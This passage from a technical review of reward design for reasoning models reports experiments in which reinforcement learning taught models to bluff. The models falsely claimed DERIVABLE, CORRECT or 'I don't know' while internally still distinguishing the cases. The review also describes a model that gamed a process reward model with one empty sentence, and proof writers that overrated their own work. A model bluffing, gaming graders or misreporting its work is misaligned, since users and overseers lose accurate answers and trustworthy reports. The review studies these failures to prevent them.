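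The Datalog reward deliberately imitates this situation. A valid proof receives 1, a valid closure receives r, and a claim of DERIVABLE without a valid proof still receives b = 0.6. Making that claim on an underivable problem is the bluff. The checker gives the same result for a bluff as for a failed proof of a derivable goal, so any reward based only on the checker must be the same for both.

For the same reason, if such a reward is higher for valid certificates than for invalid ones, it can make a bluff the safe choice on only one side. An unsupported DERIVABLE can beat an honest attempt at a closure only if it earns more than a failed closure. The opposite bluff, an unsupported UNDERIVABLE, would have to earn more than a failed proof, which contradicts the first condition.

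### The pull of the other programs

The simple threshold leaves out the programs on which CORRECT is the right answer. Training makes the model say CORRECT more often on those, and the habit carries over to buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a corrected condition for a single training step to make the model more honest:

p̃·r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o·c) / (W_t·b)

The terms depend on h, the probability that the model outputs BUGGY for a given program. Each program has weight h(1 − h), which is 0.25 when h is 0.5 and about 0.01 when h is 0.99 or 0.01. W_t is the total weight of the buggy programs and W_o that of the correct ones. The success rate p̃ is p averaged with these weights, and c is the reward for the right verdict minus the reward for the wrong one on correct programs. The coupling s (not the s of soundness) measures how far an update on a correct program moves the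 verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on another buggy program. It is 0 if updates on correct programs don't affect the verdict on buggy ones, and 1 if the model treats all programs alike.

On code, c equals b. The two total weights were almost equal before training, and most of each update carried over, so 1 + κ was close to 2, which corresponds to pr/b of about 2.1. But as the model becomes more confident in the correct programs, their weights go to zero and κ shrinks. A run that starts with pr/b between 1 and 2.1 should therefore move toward bluffing first and recover later.

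At a ratio of 1.25, a 3-billion-parameter coding model went from calling 66% of buggy programs buggy to calling none of them buggy by step 30. The share stayed at zero for about 30 steps, then rose to 39% by step 100, when training ended. In another run, the team removed κ by leaving out the correct programs. The share then rose to 92% within 10 steps, but by step 30 the model also called every correct program buggy.

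The derivation assumes that each step is small and replaces the couplings between individual programs with averages, so it gives the direction of a step but not its size. In five Datalog runs, it predicted the turn back toward honesty 4 to 8 steps too early, even after accounting for the optimizer's momentum.

### Runs on both sides of the threshold

The team measured p for each starting model, then trained it at several ratios. They counted a run as surviving if the final model gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of underivable problems or buggy programs, and as collapsed if it did so on 20% or less. Two of the Datalog models had already had an extra phase of reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid certificates, which raised p.

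| Task and model | p | All runs collapsed at pr/b = | All runs survived at pr/b = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| the same, after the extra phase | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| the same, after the extra phase | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
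| school mathematics, "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. That is a good result for a formula with no fitted constants, although the brackets for code are wide and many entries are based on a single run.

In the last row, the unchecked verdict is "I don't know". A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −λ. Adding λ to every score turns this into the earlier form, with b = λ and r = 1 + λ, and the threshold becomes λ = p/(1 − p), or about 2.34. The penalty was meant to discourage guessing, but at four times this threshold it taught the model to claim ignorance falsely. The model said "I don't know" to at least 99% of new problems, including every one that it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

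### Random pay with the same average

Some runs survived slightly below the threshold, and a control experiment shows why. In the control, which Bottman and Oblomkov call the lottery, the honest verdict received reward r at random, with probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not its certificate was valid. The average reward is the same at the start in both setups, but it increases as the model's certificates improve only with the real checker.

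On the two-level Datalog task at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered in all four runs with the checker, ending at 68% to 85%. It ended at 1% or less in all four lottery runs. With the checker, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87 during training, which raised the ratio from 0.95 to about 1.07. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checked runs survived and none of the lottery runs did.

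The paper's title refers to this race, in which the model's attempts have to become good enough before bluffs crowd them out. Before the runs on the three-level task at a ratio of 0.92 finished, the team recorded a forecast that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs recovered, but they ended 20% to 47% honest, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery runs.

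### Paying too much for finding bugs

A higher reward for valid counterexamples can hurt accuracy on correct programs, which the simple threshold doesn't account for. Training carries over between buggy and correct programs in both directions, so a strong enough push toward BUGGY on buggy programs also pushes the model toward BUGGY on correct ones. The team used measurements taken before training to predict that this harm would begin at a ratio of about 2.2 on code, then trained each model at ratios of 2 and 3. The test set had equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, so the last column is overall accuracy.

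| Model | Ratio pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | before training | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| | 2 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| | 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | before training | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| | 2 | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| | 3 | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

At a ratio of 3, both models found more bugs but called about half of the correct programs buggy, and neither was more accurate overall than before training. They did so even though answering BUGGY is never rewarded on a correct program, since no counterexample can work. Someone who measured only how many bugs the models caught would have preferred the higher reward. The useful range on code is narrow, because a ratio near 1 makes bug-finding nearly disappear before it recovers, and a ratio much above 2 makes the models call too many correct programs buggy.

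### Paying generously first

As a model's success rate rises, a smaller reward is enough to keep it honest. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose training with the checker at a generous ratio first, then cutting the reward once the success rate is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 at the lower reward.

They tested this on the three-level Datalog task, with the extra phase of training as the generous phase. That phase raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then set r to 1.39 times b, which gives a ratio of 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. In three runs, the improved model was at least 67% honest at every test and ended at 78% to 82%. The original model, trained at the same reward from the start, fell to between 4% and 15% honest before partly recovering. On the two-level task, one run that began at a ratio of 3 stayed 89% to 99% honest after they cut the ratio to 0.95.

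All three runs on the harder task started from the same improved model, so they give little evidence of how reliably the generous phase itself works. The team did not try the schedule on code, where a generous ratio has the side effect just described.

### What the collapsed models still represent

Ten collapsed models from the two-level task called every problem derivable, but their internal activations still mostly distinguished derivable problems from underivable ones. The team tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They fitted the probe to separate the two kinds of problem before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to the collapsed models. Given one problem of each kind, it scored the derivable one higher 92% to 99% of the time.

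The models therefore still contained the information, which supports calling their answers bluffs. Unlike activation patching, a probe only reads activations, so it cannot show that a model uses this information when it answers. The probe would also have been a poor lie detector without adjustment, because the scores of underivable problems had all drifted upward. With its original cutoff, it labeled 55% to 98% of them derivable, matching the models' false answers.

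### A reward designed to leave a gap

The bluffing in these experiments was avoidable. Datalog has certificates for both verdicts, and giving a reward only for valid certificates kept the models 90% to 99.5% honest throughout training. In the code task, every buggy program failed a hidden test, which was deliberately left out of the reward so that these programs could stand in for ones with bugs that real tests miss.

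Ordinary test suites catch many bugs, so a bluff is no longer certain to be rewarded. If tests exposed 90% of the buggy programs, the average reward for answering CORRECT on a buggy program would be only b/10, and by the simple comparison a much smaller reward for counterexamples would be enough. The experiments therefore show what training does when no bluff is caught, and they do not estimate how often deployed models bluff.

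The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps, with one run per setting on code. The threshold also depends on the training algorithm. Standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, would shift the threshold by an amount that depends on the group size and on how much the model's success rate varies between problems. For the model that started the two-level Datalog task with p = 0.77, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the threshold would fall from pr = b to r = b.

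## Checking each step with a logic solver

A Datalog proof is easy to check because each step applies a listed rule to listed facts. Reasoning models usually write in ordinary language, which a logic solver cannot process. Zhang and colleagues introduced PROOF-R1 in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*. It has the model write each conclusion as a logical formula, so a solver can check every step during training. In other systems, the model reasons in English and its steps are translated into logic. The solver checks these translated steps just as strictly, but a mistake in the translation can make a false conclusion look proved.

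### One step, two checks

PROOF-R1 gives the model the premises in both English and logic, along with the possible answers. One problem comes from ProverQA, a benchmark generated with the help of a language model and a theorem prover. It asks whether Jayceon stays humble, and four of its six premises matter:

- p1: Jayceon does not have raw talent.
- p2: If Jayceon is dedicated, he either achieves success or stays humble, but not both.
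- p3: Jayceon either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both.
- p5: Jayceon achieves success.

The model first reasons freely, then writes a list of formal steps. Each step cites premises or earlier steps, states one conclusion, and names one rule from a fixed list. After training, Qwen2.5-7B solved the problem in two steps and then linked the second conclusion to the matching answer.

| Step | Cites | Conclusion | Named rule |
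|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | p1, p3 | Jayceon is dedicated. | XOR elimination |
| s2 | p2, p5, s1 | Jayceon does not stay humble. | XOR elimination |

XOR elimination applies to statements of the form "one or the other, but not both". If one side is true, the other is false, and if one side is false, the other is true.

The solver uses the unsatisfiability test to check whether the cited sentences entail the conclusion. A separate program then checks whether the model applied the named rule correctly. Both steps pass the two checks.

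Suppose the model had named implication elimination, another term for modus ponens, in s2. The conclusion would still follow from the cited statements, because neither has changed. But implication elimination applied to p2 and s1 gives the whole second half of p2, that Jayceon either achieves success or stays humble, but not both. Deriving "Jayceon does not stay humble" from that requires p5 and XOR elimination. The step would therefore pass the entailment check but fail the rule check.

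A third check rejects steps that make no progress, such as repetitions and tautologies. The results determine the reward for each step:

| Result | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| wrong format | 0 | a step that names no rule |
| conclusion does not follow | 0.1 | from p1 and p3, "Jayceon is not dedicated" |
| conclusion follows, but the rule or progress check fails | 0.3 | s2 with implication elimination |
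| passes every check | 1 | s2 with XOR elimination |

The mistake in the second row is one that Qwen2.5-7B actually made before training.

For the rule check, the cited sentences only have to entail what the rule needs. In s2, for instance, the exclusive choice between success and humility is not itself a premise, but it follows from p2 and s1. Zhang and colleagues' formula for this check does not limit what the letters in a rule can stand for, so under some rules it would accept any valid step. For example, one rule infers A from "A and B", and both letters could stand for the step's own conclusion. The actual program must be stricter, since it rejects some valid steps, but the formula does not show how much stricter.

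### Accepted steps and credit for the answer

A step can cite an earlier conclusion only if the checker accepted that conclusion. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly concluded that Jayceon is not dedicated, then used that conclusion to infer that he stays humble. The checker rejected the second step because it relied on the first, which had failed.

If every step an answer depends on passes the entailment check, the premises entail the answer. The first conclusion follows from the premises alone, and each later one follows from the premises and earlier conclusions, which the premises also entail. Zhang and colleagues prove this assuming that the premises are consistent, the formulas faithfully represent the English, and the software works.

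The checker keeps two lists of accepted conclusions, one for those that passed the entailment check and a stricter one for those that also passed the rule check. In the rule check, a step can cite only premises and conclusions on the stricter list. So if s1 had named the wrong rule, s2 would have failed the rule check too, even though s2 names the right one.

PROOF-R1 traces the citations back from the answer to decide which steps get credit for a right answer. Suppose the model had also combined p5 with p6, "Superstar achieves success", into one sentence. That step would be valid, but the answer would not depend on it, so it would get no credit for a right answer and no blame for a wrong one.

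A model could in principle pad its proofs with valid but irrelevant steps, since these would still pass the checks and earn a reward. There is little sign of this in the response lengths. Qwen2.5-7B's responses averaged 354 tokens before training and 355 after it, compared with 836 after ordinary GRPO.

Apart from some later adjustments, the training signal for a step that supports the answer is

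signal = 3 · (step reward − recent average for that rule) + outcome advantage

where the outcome advantage is the same as in GRPO. Suppose half of the answers are right, so the outcome advantage is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the recent average for the rule is 0.5, a fully correct step in a wrong response gets 3 × 0.5 − 1 = +0.5. An invalid step in a right response gets 3 × (−0.4) + 1 = −0.2. Under an outcome reward alone, both signs would be reversed.

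A correct final answer can still outweigh a failed check on one of its steps. If only one answer in eight is right, its outcome advantage is about 2.65, and an invalid step that supports it still gets +1.45. Zhang and colleagues also keep the recent average between 0.3 and 0.7. A valid step that names the wrong rule has a reward of only 0.3, so the checks never favor it.

### Results for answers and steps

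Zhang and colleagues report accuracy over three attempts at each problem and two rates for the individual steps. The formal verification rate is the share of eligible steps whose conclusions follow from the sentences they cite. The rule verification rate is the share that correctly apply the rule they name. Both rates pool the steps from all responses, including those with wrong answers, so longer responses count for more.

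Qwen3-8B was trained on ProverQA, then tested on the human-annotated FOLIO problems and on ProofWriter, a benchmark of generated sets of facts and rules.

| Benchmark | Training | Right answers | Formal verification | Rule verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | none | 88.89% | 64.46% | 38.87% |
| | imitation of correct proofs | 85.62% | 63.22% | 41.03% |
| | PROOF-R1 | 90.85% | 82.58% | 59.70% |
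| ProofWriter | none | 80.89% | 77.07% | 51.78% |
| | imitation of correct proofs | 82.22% | 64.72% | 40.97% |
| | PROOF-R1 | 94.89% | 97.57% | 85.46% |

Before training, the model answered 89% of the FOLIO questions correctly, but more than a third of its steps did not follow from what they cited. Training improved the steps far more than the answers. The FOLIO test has only 51 problems, each attempted three times, so the rise in accuracy amounts to three more correct answers out of 153.

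For FOLIO, the researchers added seven kinds of rule for "all" and "some" to the prompt and the checker. The trained model did at least as well on the new rules (a rule verification rate of 63.08%) as on the old ones (58.87%).

The team removed the step checks and the tracing of credit one at a time to separate their effects, and tested the models on the hardest ProverQA problems.

| Model | Version | Right answers | Formal verification | Rule verification |
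|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | no step checks | 37.86% | 40.16% | 11.65% |
| | no tracing of credit | 41.37% | 44.18% | 16.69% |
| | full PROOF-R1 | 44.89% | 58.74% | 19.38% |
| Qwen3-8B | no step checks | 90.28% | 82.52% | 57.73% |
| | no tracing of credit | 89.61% | 93.55% | 85.71% |
| | full PROOF-R1 | 92.63% | 93.55% | 90.22% |

For Qwen3-8B, removing the step checks lowered rule verification by 32 points but accuracy by only about 2, so checking only the answers would have missed most of the decline. The weaker model needed both parts to write valid steps, and even then it seldom applied the named rules correctly.

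The checks add little training time. For Qwen2.5-7B, 100 training steps took 2.73 hours with PROOF-R1 and 2.64 hours with ordinary GRPO.

### Certifying a step without the listed rules

After training, the entailment and rule-check scores for steps on FOLIO were still about 23 points apart. Many steps were therefore valid even though they failed the rule check. The entailment check certifies these steps without using the list of rules, and the guarantee that the premises entail the answer does not depend on the rule check.

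The gap does not measure how often the model reasoned in ways the list leaves out, because some steps only named the wrong rule and others cited a step that had failed the rule check. One wrong name near the start of a long proof can make many later steps fail.

The entailment check also accepts steps that skip intermediate reasoning. For example, Jayceon's problem can be solved in one valid step that cites p1, p2, p3 and p5 and concludes that he does not stay humble. The solver would confirm that step, but a reader who could not see why the conclusion follows would learn little from it. The rule check is meant to keep steps small enough to follow, but its published formula might accept this one too.

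Without the listed rules, the certificate still depends on the solver and on the classical logic it implements. The solver appears reliable. Zhang and colleagues rechecked 31,588 steps with three other programs, including the proof assistant Isabelle, and no result contradicted that of the original solver, Z3. But all four programs used the same formulas, so their agreement cannot show that the formulas match the English.

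### From solving problems to training models

In earlier systems such as Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, a language model translated the problem into logic and a solver found the answer. Logic-LM also sent the solver's error messages back to the model so it could correct its translation. This approach can produce a reliable answer, but it does not check or improve the model's own reasoning.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies a solver to a model's chain of thought. A language model translates each step into formal logic, and the solver, Z3, tests whether the step follows from what came before. If it does not, the language model searches for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense. VeriCoT can then report that a step contradicts earlier ones, lacks support or cannot be translated. The team also used it to select training examples. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on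 ProofWriter was 47.5% before this training, 47.3% after training it to imitate randomly chosen chains of thought, and 51.1% after training it to imitate chains that had passed the check.

In *LogicReward*, Xu, Fei and colleagues (2025) turned the checks into a score. They generated eight responses to each of about 6,000 questions, used Isabelle to check the steps, and trained models to imitate the best response and prefer it to the worst. If Isabelle cannot parse a translated step, the logic score instead uses the average probability that the model gave to the step's tokens. A step to which the model gave high probability can therefore score close to 1 when its translation cannot be parsed, while a well-translated invalid step scores 0.

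It is unclear how much the solver helped. Xu and colleagues report an average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B of 71.4% with their score and 66.0% with a trained reward model, but the eight results they list average 68.9% and 67.3%. In a later comparison on a similar set of benchmarks, their released Llama model averaged 43%, below the original Llama's 55%. It scored below 2% on one benchmark, far worse than guessing, which suggests that a mismatch in answer format partly caused the drop.

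Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) brought the solver into reinforcement learning with PRoSFI, which they describe in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*. They first asked a 7-billion-parameter model to write complete proofs in Lean, but few of the proofs compiled. In PRoSFI, the model writes only the formal conclusion of each step, and a solver checks whether it follows. The reward for a whole response is 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but a step fails, 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is right, and 0 otherwise. PROOF-R1 uses the same four values but applies them to each step, so one bad step does not lower the reward for the others.

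On hard ProverQA problems, an outcome reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 46.0% to 91.31%, but a language-model judge rated only 21.97% of the responses as both correct and soundly reasoned. PRoSFI reached 92.97% accuracy, and the judge accepted 76.07% of its responses. Chen and colleagues note that the English reasoning may be flawed even if the solver accepts every formal step, because the formal steps may leave part of it out. The same is true of the free reasoning before the formal steps in PROOF-R1.

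PRoSFI's results are hard to compare with PROOF-R1's. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on hard ProverQA problems, PROOF-R1 reached 44.89%, and no other method they tested, including their own version of PRoSFI, exceeded 40.03%. Chen and colleagues had reported more than twice that for PRoSFI, but they left out problems whose answer is "uncertain", which makes guessing easier, and used different training settings. PROOF-R1's lead could therefore depend on the settings.

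*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes SPRING, a system that rewards a valid step only if it adds something that the previously accepted deductions do not already imply. SPRING compares each step with those deductions rather than with the puzzle's premises, because the premises already imply every valid conclusion. On ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, SPRING's solve rate was up to 15.43 percentage points higher than that of the best method that rewarded only answers.

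### Checking while the model writes

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step before the model moves on. The model lists the premises it is using, any background assumptions, and a new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into logic and judges whether the assumptions are acceptable, and Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows. If the combined score is too low, the model receives a description of the problem and rewrites the step.

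Averaged over eight benchmarks, this produced many more fully verified responses:

| Model | Right answers | Right answers with every step verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 21.5% → 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% → 70.6% | 16.3% → 35.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 9.2% → 32.8% |

Even with LogicTrack, more than half of the responses from each of these models had a wrong answer or an unverified step. After repeated failures, the system keeps the best-scoring attempt and continues, so a finished response can include steps that never passed the check. The step results may also overstate the method's benefit, because the same kind of check guides the rewriting and measures the outcome. Some of the improvement could come from phrasing that is easier for GPT-4o-mini to translate.

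Hu and colleagues also trained models on records of these corrections so that they could backtrack without a solver. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose to 68.1%, higher than with LogicTrack itself, but the share of its steps that failed the check barely changed, going from 42% to about 43%.

### A valid proof of the wrong claim

Suppose every applicant for a job has a degree or work experience, and one applicant, Priya, has a degree. The "or" here allows for both. If a language model translates it as "one or the other, but not both", the formal premises entail that Priya has no work experience, although the original sentences do not. The solver will confirm the conclusion, and the step correctly applies XOR elimination, as s2 did in Jayceon's problem.

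In the earlier example about building access, a translation error made a flawless checker reject a valid inference. Here the error makes the checker accept an invalid one, and checking the proof more carefully would not reveal the problem.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Correctness* that language models confuse the two meanings of "or", so they added examples to their translation prompt to prevent this. Their system, MATP, translates premises and reasoning into logic so that a theorem prover can check them. On 10,830 responses from ten models, it translated more than 99% of sentences correctly for ProofWriter and another benchmark with simple wording, but was less accurate on FOLIO. Most of the system's failures came from translation.

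Even if 99% of sentences are translated correctly, a problem with 20 sentences would have a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of a perfect translation, assuming mistakes are independent. MATP also retries a translation when the resulting answer contradicts the answer key, which isn't possible for a new question whose answer is unknown.

### Premises that nobody stated

Even with a perfect translation, the solver may fail to confirm a valid step, because people leave out premises they consider obvious. In an example from Feng and colleagues, Charlie was born in 2005, and the model concludes that he is at most 18 in 2023. The solver cannot confirm this until someone adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

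Such gaps are common. The table compares how often chains of thought passed with and without VeriCoT's search for missing premises. The last two columns show how often the answer was right among chains that passed the full check and among all chains.

| Benchmark | Passed without added premises | Passed with added premises | Right answers, passed chains | Right answers, all chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
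| ProofWriter | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

On ProofWriter, passing the check is good evidence that the answer is right. On biomedical questions it raises the chance by only three points.

Adding premises can also hide a mistake. For example, the fallacious argument that Alex lacks access because Alex is not a manager becomes valid if someone adds the premise that only managers have access. A language model looking for a premise that makes the step valid may add this one, and the solver will then accept the argument.

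In a sample of 300 cases, Xu and colleagues found that some of the steps Isabelle rejected were invalid, while others looked valid but relied on an unstated assumption. For some responses, they had a language model revise the assumptions until Isabelle accepted the step or the model reached a limit on attempts. These revisions can supply an obvious premise that a valid step left out, but they can also lead Isabelle to accept a fallacy.

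VeriCoT and LogicTrack therefore use a language model to judge the added premises. VeriCoT's judge rated 83.9% of the common-sense premises added to tax-law problems as acceptable. The judge can also be wrong, and the solver cannot correct its mistakes because it only tests what follows from the premises it receives.

VeriCoT can prove that the translated reasoning follows from the formal premises, but Feng and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, acknowledge that it cannot guarantee that the original reasoning or the premises are correct. The same limit applies to any commercial service that uses a language model to translate a customer's documents into logic. To rely on the service's proofs, the customer would need someone to compare the formal premises with the documents.

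## Grading proofs in ordinary language with a trained model

A language model can be trained to grade proofs written in ordinary language as mathematicians do. A logic solver can't check most mathematical proofs because it needs formulas, and nobody has translated them. An answer key doesn't help either, because a problem that asks for a proof already states the conclusion. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such a grader to train DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, to write proofs that score well. The grader learned what counts as a good proof from experts' scores and has no list of permitted inferences.

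### Human labels on individual steps

The approach goes back to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step of math solutions written by a model as right, wrong or neutral. The team collected about 800,000 labels and used them to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is right. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so steps rated 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40 gave a score of about 0.39.

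To test the process reward model, the team generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems and used the model to choose one per problem. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The step scores therefore helped find right answers, but the test did not measure whether the chosen solutions were valid throughout.

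Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first mistake, so most labels are positive. Process reward models trained on such data often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps.

Human labels are also expensive, so developers began to label steps automatically, for example by sampling several continuations from a step and counting how many reach the right answer. For problems with an answer key, many stopped scoring steps altogether. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models now rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which usually rewards only the final answer.

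### Training against a process reward model

Reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on a grader than choosing among finished solutions does, because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three open process reward models withstand this pressure. Two are from the Skywork family and one is from Qwen, and all give scores between 0 and 1.

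The team first edited existing solutions. Rewording one without changing its mathematics usually moved the score by less than 0.1, as it should. Edits that spoiled the reasoning had uneven effects:

| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| different numbers in the question, same solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| an unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
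| an unrelated question, same solution | −0.32 | −0.20 |

The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. With the smaller Skywork grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. With the Qwen grader, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The Qwen grader scores a solution by its worst step, and a response with no mathematical claims has no wrong step.

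To find out what the Skywork grader was rewarding, the team reworded the solutions the trained model wrote for new problems. Their average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472, while the untrained model averaged 0.246. Wording alone accounted for 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy was so low that this is poor evidence of better mathematics.

AIME problems are very hard for a model this small, so accuracy might have stayed low under any reward. The experiment shows that the reward can rise almost to its maximum without the answers improving, but not how often this would happen with a stronger model.

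Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for text that raises the score of a flawed solution. The search worked very well on the smallest grader, hardly at all on the larger Skywork model, and not at all on Qwen. Yet reinforcement learning exploited the Qwen grader most completely, so a grader that resists one kind of attack can still fail under another.

### Checking whether the reported faults are real

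DeepSeek had avoided trained reward models when it built DeepSeek-R1, because of reward hacking. Without an answer key for proofs, it returned to them, but added a second grader to check the first. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs. They had an earlier DeepSeek model write the proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them on three levels:

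- **1:** complete and rigorous, with every step clearly justified
- **0.5:** sound overall, but with minor errors or omitted details
- **0:** fatal errors or critical gaps

The grader reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then writes a summary of the faults and gives a score s′. If the expert's score is s, the grader's reward is

R = R_format · R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

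R_format is 1 if the report contains both a summary and a score, and 0 otherwise. A model that gives 0.5 to a proof that deserves 0 earns a reward of 0.5.

This formula has a loophole. When a proof deserves 0, the grader can earn the full reward by giving it 0 for faults that do not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the grader's reports and trained a second grader, the "meta-verifier", on those scores. It judges whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. Its verdict R_meta multiplies the first grader's reward:

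R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

A correct score justified by invented faults should now earn little or no reward. On proofs not used in training, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate. This improvement was measured by the meta-verifier, whose verdicts had also served as the training reward, so human experts might have found a smaller one.

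### A proof writer that grades itself

The third part of the system is the proof writer, whose reward is the score that the first grader gives its proof. Shao and colleagues found that when they asked the writer to produce a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. This is evidence that a model grades its own work too leniently. Showing that it grades its own proofs more leniently than other people's would require having it grade both.

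To correct this, they made part of the reward depend on the self-assessment. The writer produces a proof Y and an analysis Z in which it gives itself a score s′. If the grader gives the proof a score of s, the writer's reward is

R = R_format · (0.76 · s + 0.24 · R_Z), where R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta(Z)

With the right format and a fully justified analysis, so that R_format and R_meta are both 1, the formula gives these rewards:

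| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When the grader is right, the writer earns more reward for admitting a fault than for denying it, and the most for fixing it. But s is the grader's score for the proof, which may be wrong. If the grader gives a fatally flawed proof a 1, the writer earns 1.00 for agreeing and only 0.76 for giving itself the 0 the proof deserves. The reward therefore trains the writer to predict the grader's score, which matches an honest self-assessment only when the grader is right.

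As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the grader needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated most of the labeling. They ran the grader many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier vote on every fault report. If enough reports with the lowest score survived the vote, the proof received that score. If no reported fault survived, the proof received a 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

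In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the procedure's labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure. If the grader missed a proof's flaw on every attempt, the proof would enter the next round labeled as correct.

### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs, each graded 64 times. It revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 gradings. Mathematicians then scored the best proof for each problem.

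| Competition | Result | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors on the other | 98.3% |

Both olympiad results are at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beat the best human score of 90. These results are the best evidence for the method because humans did the final scoring. For other results in the paper, including a comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems, DeepSeek used the same grader it had used to train the model.

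Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 gradings, and on the other problems the model that wrote the proofs usually found real faults in them. So the grader judged proofs well on these 24 problems, which are of the same general kind as the ones it was trained on.

### Planted and annotated errors

Writing a good proof and grading one are different skills. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs.

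Researchers can test a grader by planting errors of known severity. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes into model solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each mistake, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, was meant to cost a certain number of points. The resulting 48 flawed solutions were graded from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement between graders with a statistic that corrects for chance, counts large disagreements more heavily, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between two human experts was 0.76, higher than the agreement between any of the 20 models and the human grades.

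Even the experts agreed exactly on the grade for only 58% of the solutions, though they were within one point of each other on 85%. A model trained to match such grades has no single correct grade to learn, at least where partial credit is involved.

Barkallah and colleagues used naturally occurring errors. In one AI-written olympiad solution, an earlier step proves that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later step treats this as proof that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the condition but contains both a positive and a negative number. In a long proof, the two statements may be pages apart.

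Their remedy is to have a language model rewrite the proof as separate blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks the blocks one at a time, and a final pass determines which reported faults matter. The blocks are still in ordinary language, so no solver checks them and the rewriting can introduce errors.

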